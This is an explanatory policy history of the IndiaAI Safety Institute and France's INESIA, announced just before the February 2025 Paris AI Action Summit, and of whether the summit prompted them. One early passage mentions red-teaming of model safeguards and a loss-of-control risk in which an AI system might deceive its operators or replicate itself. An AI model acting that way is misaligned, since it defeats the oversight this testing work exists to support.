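# France's and India's AI safety institutes and the Paris AI Action Summit of February 2025

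## AI summits and government safety institutes before Paris

India announced an AI safety institute on 30 January 2025, and France announced its own the next day. AI safety institutes are government-backed bodies that test advanced AI models for risks and develop methods for doing so. France hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10–11 February, with India as co-chair. It was the third in a series of intergovernmental AI summits that the United Kingdom began at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Other governments had also announced institutes around the time of each of the first two summits.

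The two main explanations for this sequence are that France and India created their institutes for the Paris summit, and that the institutes came from earlier plans and domestic needs and would have appeared eventually without it. The events of 2023 and 2024 show, for comparison, what governments had promised one another about institutes and how close to a summit they tended to announce them, but they do not settle which explanation is right.

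### What an institute does

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) traces the model for government AI safety institutes to the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the UK announced in April 2023, renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and turned into the AI Safety Institute in November. The paper groups the British institute with those of the United States and Japan as a "first wave". All three are technical government bodies with a mandate confined to the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers.

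Testing is the core of a safety institute's work. Staff get access to a model, if possible before the company releases it, and test it for dangerous abilities, such as helping with a cyberattack or giving expert guidance in chemistry or biology. They also attack the model's safeguards, by hand and with automated tools, to learn whether a determined user could get round them. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) adds two further areas: effects on society, such as manipulation and bias, and loss of control, where a system might deceive its operators or replicate itself. It also states that the institute is not a regulator, does not certify any system as safe, and takes no responsibility for decisions to release one. The paper argues that a public tester is needed because nobody outside the companies can verify the companies' own results, and because tests bearing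 on national security require secret knowledge that only governments hold.

An institute without regulatory powers needs a company's consent to see its unreleased models. By autumn 2024 such consent was fairly common, at least in the United States, where Elizabeth Kelly, director of the US AI Safety Institute, spoke of commitments from all the leading developers. Her remark appears in *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

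Institutes also develop methods and, within limits, exchange what they learn with other governments. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share with an International Network of AISIs?* (2025), Lara Thurnherr of King's College London proposed that the British and American institutes share testing standards and software by default, such as Inspect, the British institute's open-source testing framework. She would withhold test results on unreleased models from the wider group, because a leak could help competitors and damage the company's trust in the institute.

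The safety institutes were small. CSIS put their typical annual budget at around $10 million, though the UK's was much larger, at about £50 million, and the staff of the more established institutes at 20 to 30. The American institute was based in a standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the South Korean one in a government-funded electronics research institute, and the Singaporean one in a university centre. The European Union's AI Office also took on the tasks of a safety institute, but it is a regulator as well, with powers under the EU's AI Act.

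### Bletchley Park, Seoul and San Francisco

The AI Safety Summit met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. On the first day, 28 countries, including France and India, agreed a declaration with the EU. In the UK government's text, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), they resolved to support an international network of research on the safety of "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable models. They also put public-sector capability on their agenda, but the text does not use the word "institute".

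The Bletchley Park summit discussed institutes on its second day, in a smaller session of ten countries, the EU and ten companies. France and the French developer Mistral AI took part; India is not on the list of participants. According to the chair's statement, published by the UK government as *Safety Testing* (2023), the governments planned, "depending on their circumstances", to invest in public capability for testing and to share outcomes where they could do so safely. The UK presented its own new institute as its contribution and offered to help other countries develop theirs. The statement was the stronger of the summit's two texts, but it did not oblige any government to found an institute. The summit did give governments a reason to have one, and the UK's institute as an example to copy.

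At the second summit, held in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024, the same ten countries and the EU agreed two texts on the first day. In the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), leaders supported one another's efforts to "create or expand AI safety institutes", research programmes and other relevant bodies, and looked forward to the next summit in France. In the annex, the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), they declared a "shared ambition" to develop an international network. India was not a party to either text. Ministers at the summit agreed a separate statement on 22 May.

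The agreed text states an ambition and lists steps that cooperation "may include", such as exchanging evaluations and sharing information about models. The UK government described the agreement more strongly in its press release, *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes*, writing that it had committed nations to work together to launch the network. The practical push came from the United States, where the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, announced on the same day that the American institute would help to launch the network and would convene its counterparts near San Francisco later in the year. Her announcement appears in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*. The plan for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which its members later renamed, therefore dates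 from 21 May 2024.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began work at a meeting in San Francisco that opened on 20 November 2024, a technical meeting rather than one of the AI summits. NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network* (2024) lists ten initial members, with the United States as first chair. The other nine were the EU, the UK, France, Canada, Kenya, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Australia. Germany and Italy, which had agreed to the Seoul statement, were not initial members, and neither was India.

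Countries could join the International Network of AI Safety Institutes without having an institute of their own. Shortly before the network met, CSIS noted that two members, Kenya and Australia, had not yet made clear whether they would found one. France, also a member, had no body officially called an AI safety institute. The need to join the network therefore does not explain why France announced an institute in January 2025.

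The members adopted a joint mission statement and four areas of work: research, good practice in testing, common ways of interpreting test results, and the inclusion of countries at all stages of development. They also reported on a first joint test, in which experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes examined Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, for its general academic knowledge, its tendency to invent facts, and its performance across languages. The experts found that small differences in method could change the results, which is an argument for having a network. The members meant the test as a pilot for broader joint exercises before the Paris summit, and hoped to have shared principles on AI-generated content ready by then. The summit was thus already a deadline for the network's technical work two months before France and India made their announcements.

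### Institutes before January 2025

Months often pass between the announcement of an institute, its formal creation and the start of its work. The intervals below are the time between each institute's announcement and the nearest day of the Bletchley Park or Seoul summit, except for Japan, where the institute's creation is used instead. Where the sources give only a month, the interval is a range.

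| Institute | Announcement | Formal creation | Start of work | Days from nearest summit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 26 October 2023 | 2 November 2023, out of the Frontier AI Taskforce | Taskforce team in place before the summit | 6 before Bletchley Park (creation: 0) |
| United States | 1 November 2023 | Inside NIST; still no authorising statute in October 2024 | Early 2024 | 0 (Bletchley Park) |
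| Japan | No date confirmed | February 2024 | Still hiring in autumn 2024 | 82–100 |
| EU (AI Office) | No date confirmed | Early 2024 | Still hiring in autumn 2024 | No exact date |
| Canada | 7 April 2024 | No date confirmed | Still a plan in autumn 2024 | 44 before Seoul |
| Singapore | May 2024 | May 2024, by designation of an existing centre | Still hiring in autumn 2024 | 0–20 (Seoul) |
| South Korea | At the summit, 21–22 May 2024 | No date confirmed | Still hiring in autumn 2024 | 0 (Seoul) |

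The British date comes from *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, a letter in which the minister Donelan (2023) told a House of Lords committee that the Prime Minister had announced the institute on 26 October. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* confirms that the formal launch followed on the summit's second day. Vice President Kamala Harris announced the American institute on the first day, and CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2* counts both institutes among the summit's major tangible outcomes. The dates for Japan, Canada and Singapore come from Araujo and colleagues, who took the Canadian date from a speech in which the deputy prime minister pledged C$50 million. CSIS places the South Korean announcement at the Seoul summit.

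The Bletchley Park and Seoul summits were 201 days apart, so a date picked at random between them would be about 50 days from the nearer one on average. The British, American, Singaporean and South Korean announcements all came within 20 days of a summit. Canada's was close to the 50-day average, and Japan founded its institute near the midpoint between the summits. The announcements seem to cluster around the summits, but six countries are a small sample, and two of the four close cases, Britain and South Korea, made their announcements at summits they hosted.

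An announcement near a summit is also limited evidence of how an institute began. The UK had been building its taskforce for months before its summit, and Singapore gave a new title to its Digital Trust Centre, which it had been funding since 2022. In both cases the summit may well explain the date of the announcement, and even the name, but the staff and money came earlier. South Korea, by contrast, announced its institute in May and was still hiring and setting priorities in the autumn.

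Months before the Paris summit, outside observers expected France to follow the pattern. In May 2024 France's national metrology laboratory, LNE, and its computer science institute, Inria, had announced a joint programme for evaluating AI. CSIS thought the government might name it as France's official institute at the summit, much as South Korea had used the Seoul summit for its own. In October 2024 Araujo and colleagues speculated that France's summit might start a second wave of institutes that gave more weight to innovation and might appeal particularly to developing countries, such as India. Neither forecast explains why the two governments later acted.

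### Host and co-chair

The host of an AI summit cannot bind its guests, but it largely decides what they discuss and which results the public hears of first. For the Bletchley Park summit, the UK published five objectives two months ahead, issued a discussion paper on the risks of frontier AI a week before the opening, and commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead an international scientific report. It then wrote the closing account, *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), in its own name.

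The host government also has a reason to bring a result of its own. The British institute, launched on the summit's last day and offered "as chair", is a clear example of a summit deliverable, meaning a result that a government prepares to present at a summit or credit to it.

The UK and South Korea hosted the Seoul summit together and also co-chaired it. President Yoon Suk Yeol and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak co-chaired the leaders' session by video link, and their ministers co-chaired the next day's session. France hosted the Paris summit, and India co-chaired it without hosting. A co-chair that is not hosting helps run the meeting, puts its name to the event and can expect some influence over the outcome, but the preparation falls mainly on the host. Any pressure to have something to show should therefore have been stronger on France than on India, though a co-chair with no institute might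 have felt some of it too.

The UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), a press release from the first day at Bletchley Park, named France as host of the next in-person summit, then due within a year. The meeting slipped to February 2025 and became an "Action" summit, with safety reportedly one of five topics. The French government therefore had fifteen months, which was plenty of time to prepare an institute if it wanted one. Over those months France had joined the testing session, agreed both leaders' texts in Seoul and become a founding member of the network. India had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but had done none of those three things.

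## What India and France announced on 30 and 31 January 2025

### India, 30 January

India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute at a press event in New Delhi that was mostly about computing power. The government's Press Information Bureau published the official account, *With robust and high end Common computing facility in place* (2025), the same evening. Its headline is about a planned Indian AI model. The four lines under it cover the price of computing time, the models in preparation, 18 applications, and DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose cheap and openly available model had just startled the industry. The headline and those lines don't mention the institute, which takes up one of the release's eight headed sections.

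The main news was the result of a tender for graphics processors, the chips on which developers train AI models. In March 2024 the government had approved the IndiaAI Mission, a national AI programme with a budget of 10,372 crore rupees (about $1.2 billion), partly to give researchers and start-ups access to 10,000 of these chips. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), which runs the Mission, invited cloud companies to apply in August. Nineteen did, and on 22 January 2025 MeitY opened the price bids of the ten that had passed its technical review. On 30 January Vaishnaw announced 18,693 processors, about 10,000 of them available at the start, at less than 100 rupees an hour after a 40% subsidy. The ministry therefore had a reason to brief the press at the end of January regardless of the summit.

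Vaishnaw also opened a call for proposals to build Indian foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that others can adapt. Developers would have to train them on Indian data and could receive grants, computing credits or equity investment. He hoped for a first model within six months, though a later passage of the release gives eight to ten. Asked about DeepSeek, he said its models could run on Indian servers once they had passed security checks, so that Indian programmers could use the open code. The 18 applications covered areas such as farming, learning disabilities and climate change. The next day, Digital India's short notice *UnionMinister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025) listed four government initiatives, with the institute third, after the processors and the call for models.

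According to the government's brief description, the institute belongs to "Safe and Trusted", one of the Mission's seven pillars, and will address AI risks and "safety challenges". It will pursue research based on Indian datasets and suited to the country's social, economic, cultural and linguistic diversity, and will work with universities, start-ups, industry and ministries. It will follow a "hub and spoke model", in which a small central office would coordinate projects under the pillar, and the research institutions and companies that join the hub would carry them out.

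IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025), posted on 31 January, repeats this passage almost word for word, including the statement that the Mission "incubated" the institute. IndiaAI is a division of MeitY, so the institute was to start as part of an existing ministry programme. This meant that MeitY needed no new building or long search for rare specialists, and could draw on people who already worked at the Indian Institutes of Technology (IITs) and similar places. But coordinating separate academic projects does not give an office a team that can examine a new model in the weeks before its release, as the British and American institutes aimed to do.

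Vaishnaw described the institute's method as "a techno-legal approach", which the release does not define. In Indian technology policy, the phrase usually means that engineers build a legal requirement into a system, or supply a tool for checking compliance, rather than relying on legislation alone. The eight research projects the government presented with the institute mostly fit this meaning.

IndiaAI had selected the eight from applicants to an earlier call, so they are older than the institute. Three are tools for checking other people's systems:

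- Nishpaksh ("impartial"), for ethical certification, from the Indraprastha Institute of Information Technology in Delhi (IIIT Delhi) and the government's Telecommunication Engineering Centre;
- Parakh ("test"), for auditing algorithms, from the organisation Civic Data Labs;
- a framework for testing AI governance, from the university Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham and the same telecommunications centre.

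Another three projects deal with data. IIT Delhi, IIT Dharwad, IIIT Delhi and the telecommunications centre were to work on methods for protecting privacy, and IIT Roorkee on synthetic data, artificial records that can replace real ones. IIT Jodhpur was to work on machine unlearning, which removes the influence of particular data from a trained model without retraining it completely. In the last two projects, the National Institute of Technology in Raipur was to work on reducing bias, and the Defence Institute of Advanced Technology in Pune, with a private company, on explaining how a system reaches its results.

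The eight projects address faults that could all occur in a bank's credit-scoring software. None of them examines whether the most capable models could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. A second call for projects came somewhat closer to this, since its themes included stress-testing tools and risk assessment as well as watermarking, deepfake detection and ethical frameworks. India seems to have used the international model's title for an institute whose work came from an existing programme.

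The release mentions the recognition that the computing facility had received at Davos, but not the Paris summit or the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. If MeitY wanted an institute to show in Paris, it did not say so to its audience at home. The omission is weak evidence of the ministry's motives, though, because the ministry was careless even with the release's main subject. The processor counts it gave for each type add up to 21,576, not the stated total of 18,693.

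### France, 31 January

The next day, Clara Chappaz, the French minister for AI and digital affairs, announced the Institut national pour l'évaluation et la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle (INESIA). The economy ministry argued in a press release that France needed tools to guarantee the security of AI if it was to support the technology's development and set limits on its use in sensitive sectors, such as medicine, education, industry and information (summarised and quoted in Campus France's *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs*, 2025). Chappaz spoke more of public acceptance, saying that the institute would help people to "use AI in confidence", according to Indiplomacy (2025), a site that credits its text to the French foreign ministry.

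Unlike the Indian government, the French government linked its institute to international work on AI safety. It cited the priorities of the Seoul Declaration and wrote that INESIA would let France "play a full role in the international network of AI Safety Institutes". The Seoul texts did not oblige any government to found an institute, so the lawyer Stephanie De Giovanni (2025) overstated the connection in *The AI Race* when she described the opening as France fulfilling commitments it had made in Seoul. Campus France presented the launch as part of the summit week, although the passages it attributes to the ministry do not mention the Paris summit.

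Two government bodies direct INESIA. The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN) works under the prime minister and coordinates security policy across ministries. The Directorate General for Enterprise (DGE) is part of the economy ministry and handles industrial policy. In AI, the SGDSN looks at threats to the state, while the DGE wants the French industry to grow. Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle's *Faire de la France une puissance de l'IA* (2025), a government file of 6 February, gives a DGE address as the contact for investors who want to build data centres in France. The pairing suits an institute that is meant to guard national security and encourage the use of AI. The announcement did not explain who would decide if the two bodies disagreed.

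INESIA brings together four existing public bodies:

- **ANSSI** is the national cybersecurity agency. A hearing record of the Assemblée nationale traces it to a decree of July 2009, and lists among its tasks protecting the state's information systems and advising public administrations and operators of vital importance. The agency is attached to the SGDSN, so one of INESIA's two directing bodies is also the parent of one of its members.
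- **Inria**, the computer science institute, has coordinated the research side of France's AI strategy since 2018.
- **LNE** is the national metrology and testing laboratory. LNE (2025) counts more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems in its record, in language processing, image processing and robotics, and more than 15 years of specialisation in the field.
- **PEReN** is the state's centre of expertise on digital regulation, housed at the economy ministry. It provides data scientists to the authorities that supervise online platforms. It already worked with Inria on RegalIA, a project that studies how the algorithms of large platforms set prices and rank offers.

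INESIA could therefore count on experienced testers from its first day. But most of LNE's 15 years came before today's general-purpose models, and its record is better evidence of skill in measurement than of readiness to test the most advanced models for dangerous abilities.

The members described INESIA's missions differently. LNE lists three: evaluating the reliability and performance of AI models, securing advanced models, and supporting regulation. De Giovanni gives the second as the analysis of systemic risks in the field of national security, which is a different task because studying a risk does not necessarily make a model safer. In Inria's *On the importance of a national AI strategy* (2025), Fabien Le Voyer, the director of the institute's AI programme, listed a national research programme led by Inria first, then support for the regulator and the evaluation of systems. His list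 did not include national security. With no staff of its own to speak for the new institute, each member seems to have put first the part closest to its own work.

Le Voyer said one "major difference" between INESIA and other institutes was that INESIA would operate within the EU's AI Act, whose first provisions took effect on 2 February 2025, two days after the announcement. He expected it to supply measures and test protocols for Articles 8 to 15 of the Act, which set requirements for high-risk systems, such as accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and transparency. These requirements can apply to software for sorting job applications as well as to products built on the latest models, so INESIA's field was much wider than that of the first institutes.

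One of the first products that Le Voyer described is a leaderboard, a public ranking of language models, which Inria was to publish with LNE and other partners. The models would answer questions in French, some of them from the baccalaureate, the French school-leaving examination. The results would show users which models work well in French, but assessing dangers such as cyberattacks requires a different kind of test. France had contributed to that work too, supplying cybersecurity datasets, according to Indiplomacy, for a joint exercise led by Singapore, Japan and the UK.

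Le Voyer stated that INESIA has no legal personality and that its purpose is to let its members work together under a common strategy. It therefore cannot hire people, own computers or sign contracts in its own name. If a company agreed to let INESIA test an unreleased model, one of the members or directing bodies would have to sign the agreement. This arrangement let the French government avoid the delay of setting up a public body and use existing cooperation, since Inria had been working on these subjects with the other three members for over a year. De Giovanni adds that the government did not intend INESIA to become a regulator.

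Prime Minister François Bayrou made a stronger claim in his editorial for the file of 6 February, calling the institute "une première en Europe" (a first in Europe). The British institute and the EU's AI Office were both older, so the claim is defensible only if it is limited to EU member states.

Guillaume Avrin, France's national coordinator for AI, had already made this narrower claim in ActuIA's *After ChatGPT* (2024), a review of the national AI strategy dated 7 December 2024. He wrote that France was the only EU member state in the international network "and thus to have an AI Safety Institute". In February, LNE instead wrote that France was joining the network by creating INESIA. France was already a founding member, so Avrin was right about the membership and LNE was wrong about the order of events.

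### "Évaluation" and "sécurité"

The French name contains two nouns, "évaluation" and "sécurité", where the original British name had only "safety". "Évaluation" means measuring how well and how reliably a system performs. "Sécurité" is harder to translate, because the distinction between "sécurité" and "sûreté" varies by field. In aviation, "sécurité" means protection against accidents and "sûreté" means protection against attack. In nuclear power, "sûreté" means preventing accidents. A French reader could read "sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle" as protection against either accidents or attack.

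*Pour une Autorité française de l'IA*, by the think tank Institut Montaigne, had already called the British, American and Singaporean bodies "Instituts de Sûreté de l'IA". The government instead used "sécurité", which also appears in the full names of ANSSI and the SGDSN, where it refers to national security and protection against attackers.

ANSSI's usage may also explain why the name needed "évaluation" as well as "sécurité". ANSSI's *Cybersécurité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle* defines the cybersecurity of an AI system much like that of any other system, and leaves out reliability and model performance. An institute for "sécurité" in this sense would have had no obvious place for most of LNE's work. The government's statements give no reason for the name, so this is an inference from INESIA's membership. However, the two nouns correspond well to the two kinds of expertise that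 the institute combined.

English texts about INESIA use both "safety" and "security". LNE, Inria and Indiplomacy all translate the name with "Security". Campus France writes of "the evaluation and safety of AI" in one paragraph and of "assessing and securing artificial intelligence" in another. De Giovanni introduces INESIA as an "AI safety institute" and then translates its name with "Security". Sorbonne University's *Enabling Evidence-Based Policymaking on AI Risks* (2025) listed INESIA among the "national institutes for AI safety" due to take part in an official side event of the summit on 11 February. Writers tend to use "security" when they translate the name and "safety" when they place INESIA beside its foreign counterparts. The English word in any one text is therefore a poor guide to French policy. It also soon became a poor way to tell the institutes apart, because the British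 one replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in 2025.

### The two institutes on the day

The table compares what the two governments and the institutes' members made public at the time. The Indian column is based on the Press Information Bureau and IndiaAI. The French column is based on Campus France's summary of the ministry's release and on statements by LNE and Inria. For regulatory powers, it uses De Giovanni's description.

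| | IndiaAI Safety Institute | INESIA |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Not stated; a hub-and-spoke programme "incubated" by the IndiaAI Mission | No legal personality; a grouping of four public bodies |
| Lead ministry | MeitY, through the IndiaAI Mission | SGDSN, under the prime minister, and DGE, in the economy ministry |
| Budget stated on the day | Not stated | Not stated; LNE mentions support from the France 2030 investment plan but no sum |
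| Staff | Not stated | Not stated |
| Director | Not stated | Not stated |
| Start date | Not stated | Launched on 31 January 2025; start of joint work not stated |
| Powers | Not stated | Not meant as a regulator; right of access to models not stated |
| Link to the international network | Not stated | France's contribution to the network |

The missing budgets are the easiest omission to misread. A government might announce an institute without a budget because it wanted something ready for a summit and had not yet found the money, or because it planned to rely on existing bodies and needed little new money at first. The second explanation fits France fairly well, since its institute's four members already had staff and work in progress, and the government could support them from France 2030, a five-year plan worth €54 billion. India had eight projects and a funded Mission, but the Mission's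 money was spread over seven pillars, and nobody said how much the institute would get. Canada, by contrast, had named a sum when it announced its institute.

The lack of a director matters more. INESIA had two directing bodies and four members with different priorities, and the Indian institute was to coordinate universities and companies across the country. Each institute needed someone to choose which models to test and to ask developers for access. Neither government named that person or announced an agreement with a developer. Without such an agreement, the institutes could examine only publicly available models.

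## The case that the announcements were made for the summit

Few writers, if any, have argued outright that France or India founded its institute because of the Paris summit, though several came close. Before the summit, CSIS and Araujo and colleagues both described it as an occasion for new institutes. Campus France, the public agency that promotes French higher education abroad, wrote on the summit's opening day that INESIA "has been set up in this promising context", meaning the week of events around the summit. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), from a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, comes closest to stating a motive, but it is about a Chinese body that appeared in the same month.

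The full argument is therefore a reconstruction. It draws on these remarks and on what the French government openly prepared for the summit.

### How a summit works as a deadline

Ministries can discuss a joint institute for years, because none of them loses much by waiting. Waiting is harder when a summit is coming, because the date is public and foreign leaders will attend. A minister who wants something to show them has to settle by then who will direct the new body and who will only be a member. In France, this required an agreement between the SGDSN and the DGE, the two bodies that direct INESIA. The claim that the summit hastened their agreement is an inference, since neither the ministry's published reasons nor Inria's account of the launch covers the negotiations.

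French AI policy had a record of delay. In *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), the Cour des comptes, France's audit court, found that the government had announced the second phase of its AI strategy in November 2021 but carried out most of it only from 2023 onward. By mid-2025 it had used 35% of the money. The government launched the third phase after a meeting of its interministerial AI committee just before the summit.

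Some of the people responsible for INESIA were also preparing other work for the summit. Clara Chappaz, who announced INESIA, launched a set of challenges called "Convergence IA" with the summit in view, according to the French government's *Sommet pour l'action sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2024), a press release of 29 November. She launched them with Anne Bouverot, the president's envoy for the summit, and Bruno Bonnell, who ran the France 2030 investment plan. On 10 February 2025, the government presented the results, which included a tool for comparing the energy performance of more than 200 AI models and a new ranking of the security of AI systems. ANSSI, one of INESIA's four members, reported in its own *Sommet pour l'action sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2025) that it had used the summit to present the conclusions of several months' work on AI and cybersecurity.

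France may also have wanted to protect its reputation as host. Neuillé (2025) wrote in *From Safety To Action* that President Macron hoped to use the summit to promote French leadership on AI. That was harder while guests such as the UK, the United States and Japan had official institutes and France did not. Institut Montaigne had warned in January 2024 that France was now behind in this respect, and by December the national AI coordinator was writing as though the country already had an institute. Sorbonne University was also due to co-organise an official side event on 11 February about the role of safety institutes in policymaking. It would have been awkward to hold that discussion in Paris with a British institute and no French one. However, no French official admitted to such a worry, so this motive is also part of the reconstruction.

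India was under some pressure too, though less. It was co-chairing the summit without belonging to the international network, and it had expressed interest in hosting the next one, according to AI Knowledge Consortium's *Neural Network* (2025), an Indian policy newsletter. A government that wanted to lead the series could reasonably want the kind of body that the British and South Korean hosts had presented at their own summits. *Neural Network* does not draw this conclusion and reports the institute and the summit as separate items.

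Both governments could meet a deadline at short notice because they were giving a name to existing work, which requires little more than the consent of the people who run it. Canada had also spread its institute's mandate over several organisations, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). Canada announced its institute 44 days before the Seoul summit, so this design does not prove that the French and Indian announcements were rushed. But it left the ministers in Paris and New Delhi fairly free to choose the day.

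### Cause, date and publicity

"Made for the summit" can mean three things, and it is easy to offer evidence for one as if it supported the others.

| Claim | What would have happened without the summit | Evidence it would need |
|---|---|---|
| The summit caused the institute | No institute, or one only years later | Records showing that ministers took up the idea, or revived a shelved one, in order to have an institute for the summit |
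| The summit fixed the date | The same institute, announced at another time | A timetable or an official's account showing that the ministry chose the day with the summit in mind |
| The summit gave the institute publicity | The same institute on the same day, with a smaller audience | Speeches, posts and events around the summit that featured the institute |

In France, Inria had already been working with the institute's other three members for over a year, but this does not rule out the summit as the reason for the announcement, because the summit had been planned for just as long. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 31* (2025), Bouverot told a parliamentary committee on 5 February that Macron had decided to hold it more than a year earlier, after the Bletchley Park summit. The four bodies may therefore have started their joint work with the Paris summit already in view.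 However, Inria had held agreements with the individual bodies for several years, and its RegalIA project dates from 2020, so the summit cannot have caused those ties. It may have led somebody to turn them into an institute, but no document from inside the government shows that it did.

The evidence that India announced its institute for the summit is even weaker. NeGD's *Media Interaction on IndiaAI's safe & secure indigenous AI model* (2025), a notice from the government's e-governance division, gives the need for AI safety as the minister's reason for the institute. Neither this notice nor the one from Digital India mentions the summit.

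The claim about the date is more plausible, since both governments could choose the day, but anyone making it has to explain why France announced INESIA ten days early. If the French government wanted something to show for the summit, an announcement on 10 February would have had a much larger audience. A defender of the claim can reply that about a hundred events were competing for attention that week, and that Bouverot had two bigger initiatives to announce, a foundation for AI in the public interest and a coalition for sustainable AI. Launching the institute at the end of January avoided that competition and let its members appear in Paris under the new name. This is a reasonable guess about how a press office thinks, but if announcements at a summit and ten days before it both count as support, the claim becomes difficult to test.

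Official statements give this case little support. The economy ministry had pointed to Seoul, and the foreign ministry's text, as reposted by Indiplomacy, refers to Bletchley Park. Campus France did connect the launch to the Paris summit, but it is a weak source on the reasons for the announcement because it was imprecise about the date. It wrote that the government had announced INESIA just as the summit week opened, but the week opened on 6 February, six days after the announcement.

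The claim about publicity is the easiest to document, at least for France. Prime Minister Bayrou praised the institute in the file that the Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle published four days before the summit. LNE posted its notice about the launch on the summit's opening day, and INESIA was provisionally due to attend the side event on safety institutes. Inria said that two of its contributions to the summit's strand on trust came through INESIA, a report on the cybersecurity risks of AI and the ranking of language models in French. This is the most direct official link between the institute and the summit, but it concerns INESIA's part in the programme, and Inria did not claim that the government had created INESIA for that purpose.

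MeitY, by contrast, made little use of the summit. It publicised the institute on social media on 4 February, six days before the opening, in a post that LatestLY's *IndiaAI Safety Institute Launched by MeitY Under IndiaAI Mission* (2025) reproduces. The post's four hashtags cover subjects such as Digital India and responsible AI, but not the summit. On 10 February the IndiaAI Mission helped to run an official side event in Paris, a French-Indian round table on AI policy. According to PIB's *Second India France AI Policy Roundtable* (2025), the Indian government's principal scientific adviser, Ajay Kumar Sood, spoke there about India's priorities. The published list of these priorities includes a "techno-legal framework" and collaboration on AI safety, but not the new institute, although the round table was a very suitable place to mention it.

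### The coincidence in numbers

The dates themselves are the most striking evidence for this reading. From 23 May 2024, the day after the Seoul summit ended, to 9 February 2025, the day before the Paris summit began, there are 263 days. Both announcements fell in the last 11. Suppose that each government had picked its day at random, with every day equally likely and neither choice affecting the other. The chance that one particular announcement would land in the last 11 days is 11/263, or about 4.2%. The chance that both would is

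(11/263)² ≈ 0.0017,

or about 1 in 570.

This small number is the probability of seeing such dates if governments chose them at random, not the probability that the summit was irrelevant. Governments don't choose dates at random, because ministries announce things when a tender closes, a law takes effect or a rival country surprises them.

The calculation also uses a window and a pair of countries picked after the announcements were known. The window is 11 days long only because it starts on the day of India's announcement. A 30-day window chosen in advance would give (30/263)², about 0.013, or 1 in 77. The choice of countries matters even more. If ten governments each announced an institute on a random day in the period, the chance that at least two of the announcements would fall in the last 11 days would be about 6%. Someone who then counted only those two would still calculate 0.0017.

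The 0.17% figure also assumes that the two dates were independent. Both announcements came soon after the shock of DeepSeek's model, and PTC News' *India plans to create its own AI model* (2025) opens its report on Vaishnaw's press event with DeepSeek, not the institute. If the same shock prompted both governments to act, the second date adds little evidence to the first, and the relevant figure is closer to 4.2% than to 0.17%. Each government also had a local reason to act. India had its tender for processors, and France had the start of the EU's AI Act, which De Giovanni mentions alongside the French launch.

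DeepSeek is an unlikely reason for INESIA, whose members had been working together for over a year, and the AI Act has no bearing on India. Explaining both dates without the summit probably requires two separate local causes that happened to fall in the same week. The summit was a single event that mattered to both governments, which is some evidence that the announcements were made for it.

The figure of 0.0017 counts against random dates, but it does not show what the summit did. If the summit caused the institutes to be created, or only fixed the dates of the announcements, the announcements should come at the summit or shortly before it. If the summit gave the institutes no more than publicity, something else set the dates. The Indian tender and the AI Act are both candidates, and both lead to the same few days. Papers from the two ministries might show which explanation is right.

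### The Chinese association

A Chinese counterpart to the safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), held an official side event in Paris on 11 February 2025. *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University, 2025), the organisers' own account, describes the association as China's equivalent of an AI safety institute and reports more than 150 registrations. *Chinese association unveils AI safety, development initiative at Paris Summit* (2025), from the regulatory news service MLex, calls the association "semi-governmental" and confirms that it presented a six-point initiative there. In Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit*, an attendee counted the association among the main points of interest on the Chinese side, while the official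 delegation under Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing kept a low profile.

CnAISDA is a network of eight existing institutions, among them Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The Paris summit set the date of its announcement but did not cause its creation. Singer and colleagues trace the project to the period after the Bletchley Park summit, when a group of well-connected Chinese experts wanted a counterpart to the British and American institutes. In June 2024 several of them spoke in favour of one at a conference in Beijing. Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai then seemed to be competing for the role, and in September the researcher Zeng Yi showed a slide at the United Nations that named a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". The official announcement came months later, at the Paris summit.

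DigiChina suggests why a summit mattered to this group. China was not a member of the international network when it met in San Francisco, apparently in part because it had no institute. The association's stated purpose was to represent China in dialogue with institutes abroad, and its website was only in English, so a summit with its foreign counterparts was the natural place to start. DigiChina also raises the possibility that Chinese officials had held back earlier for fear of announcing an institute and then not being invited, which would mean that fear of embarrassment can delay an announcement as well as hasten one.

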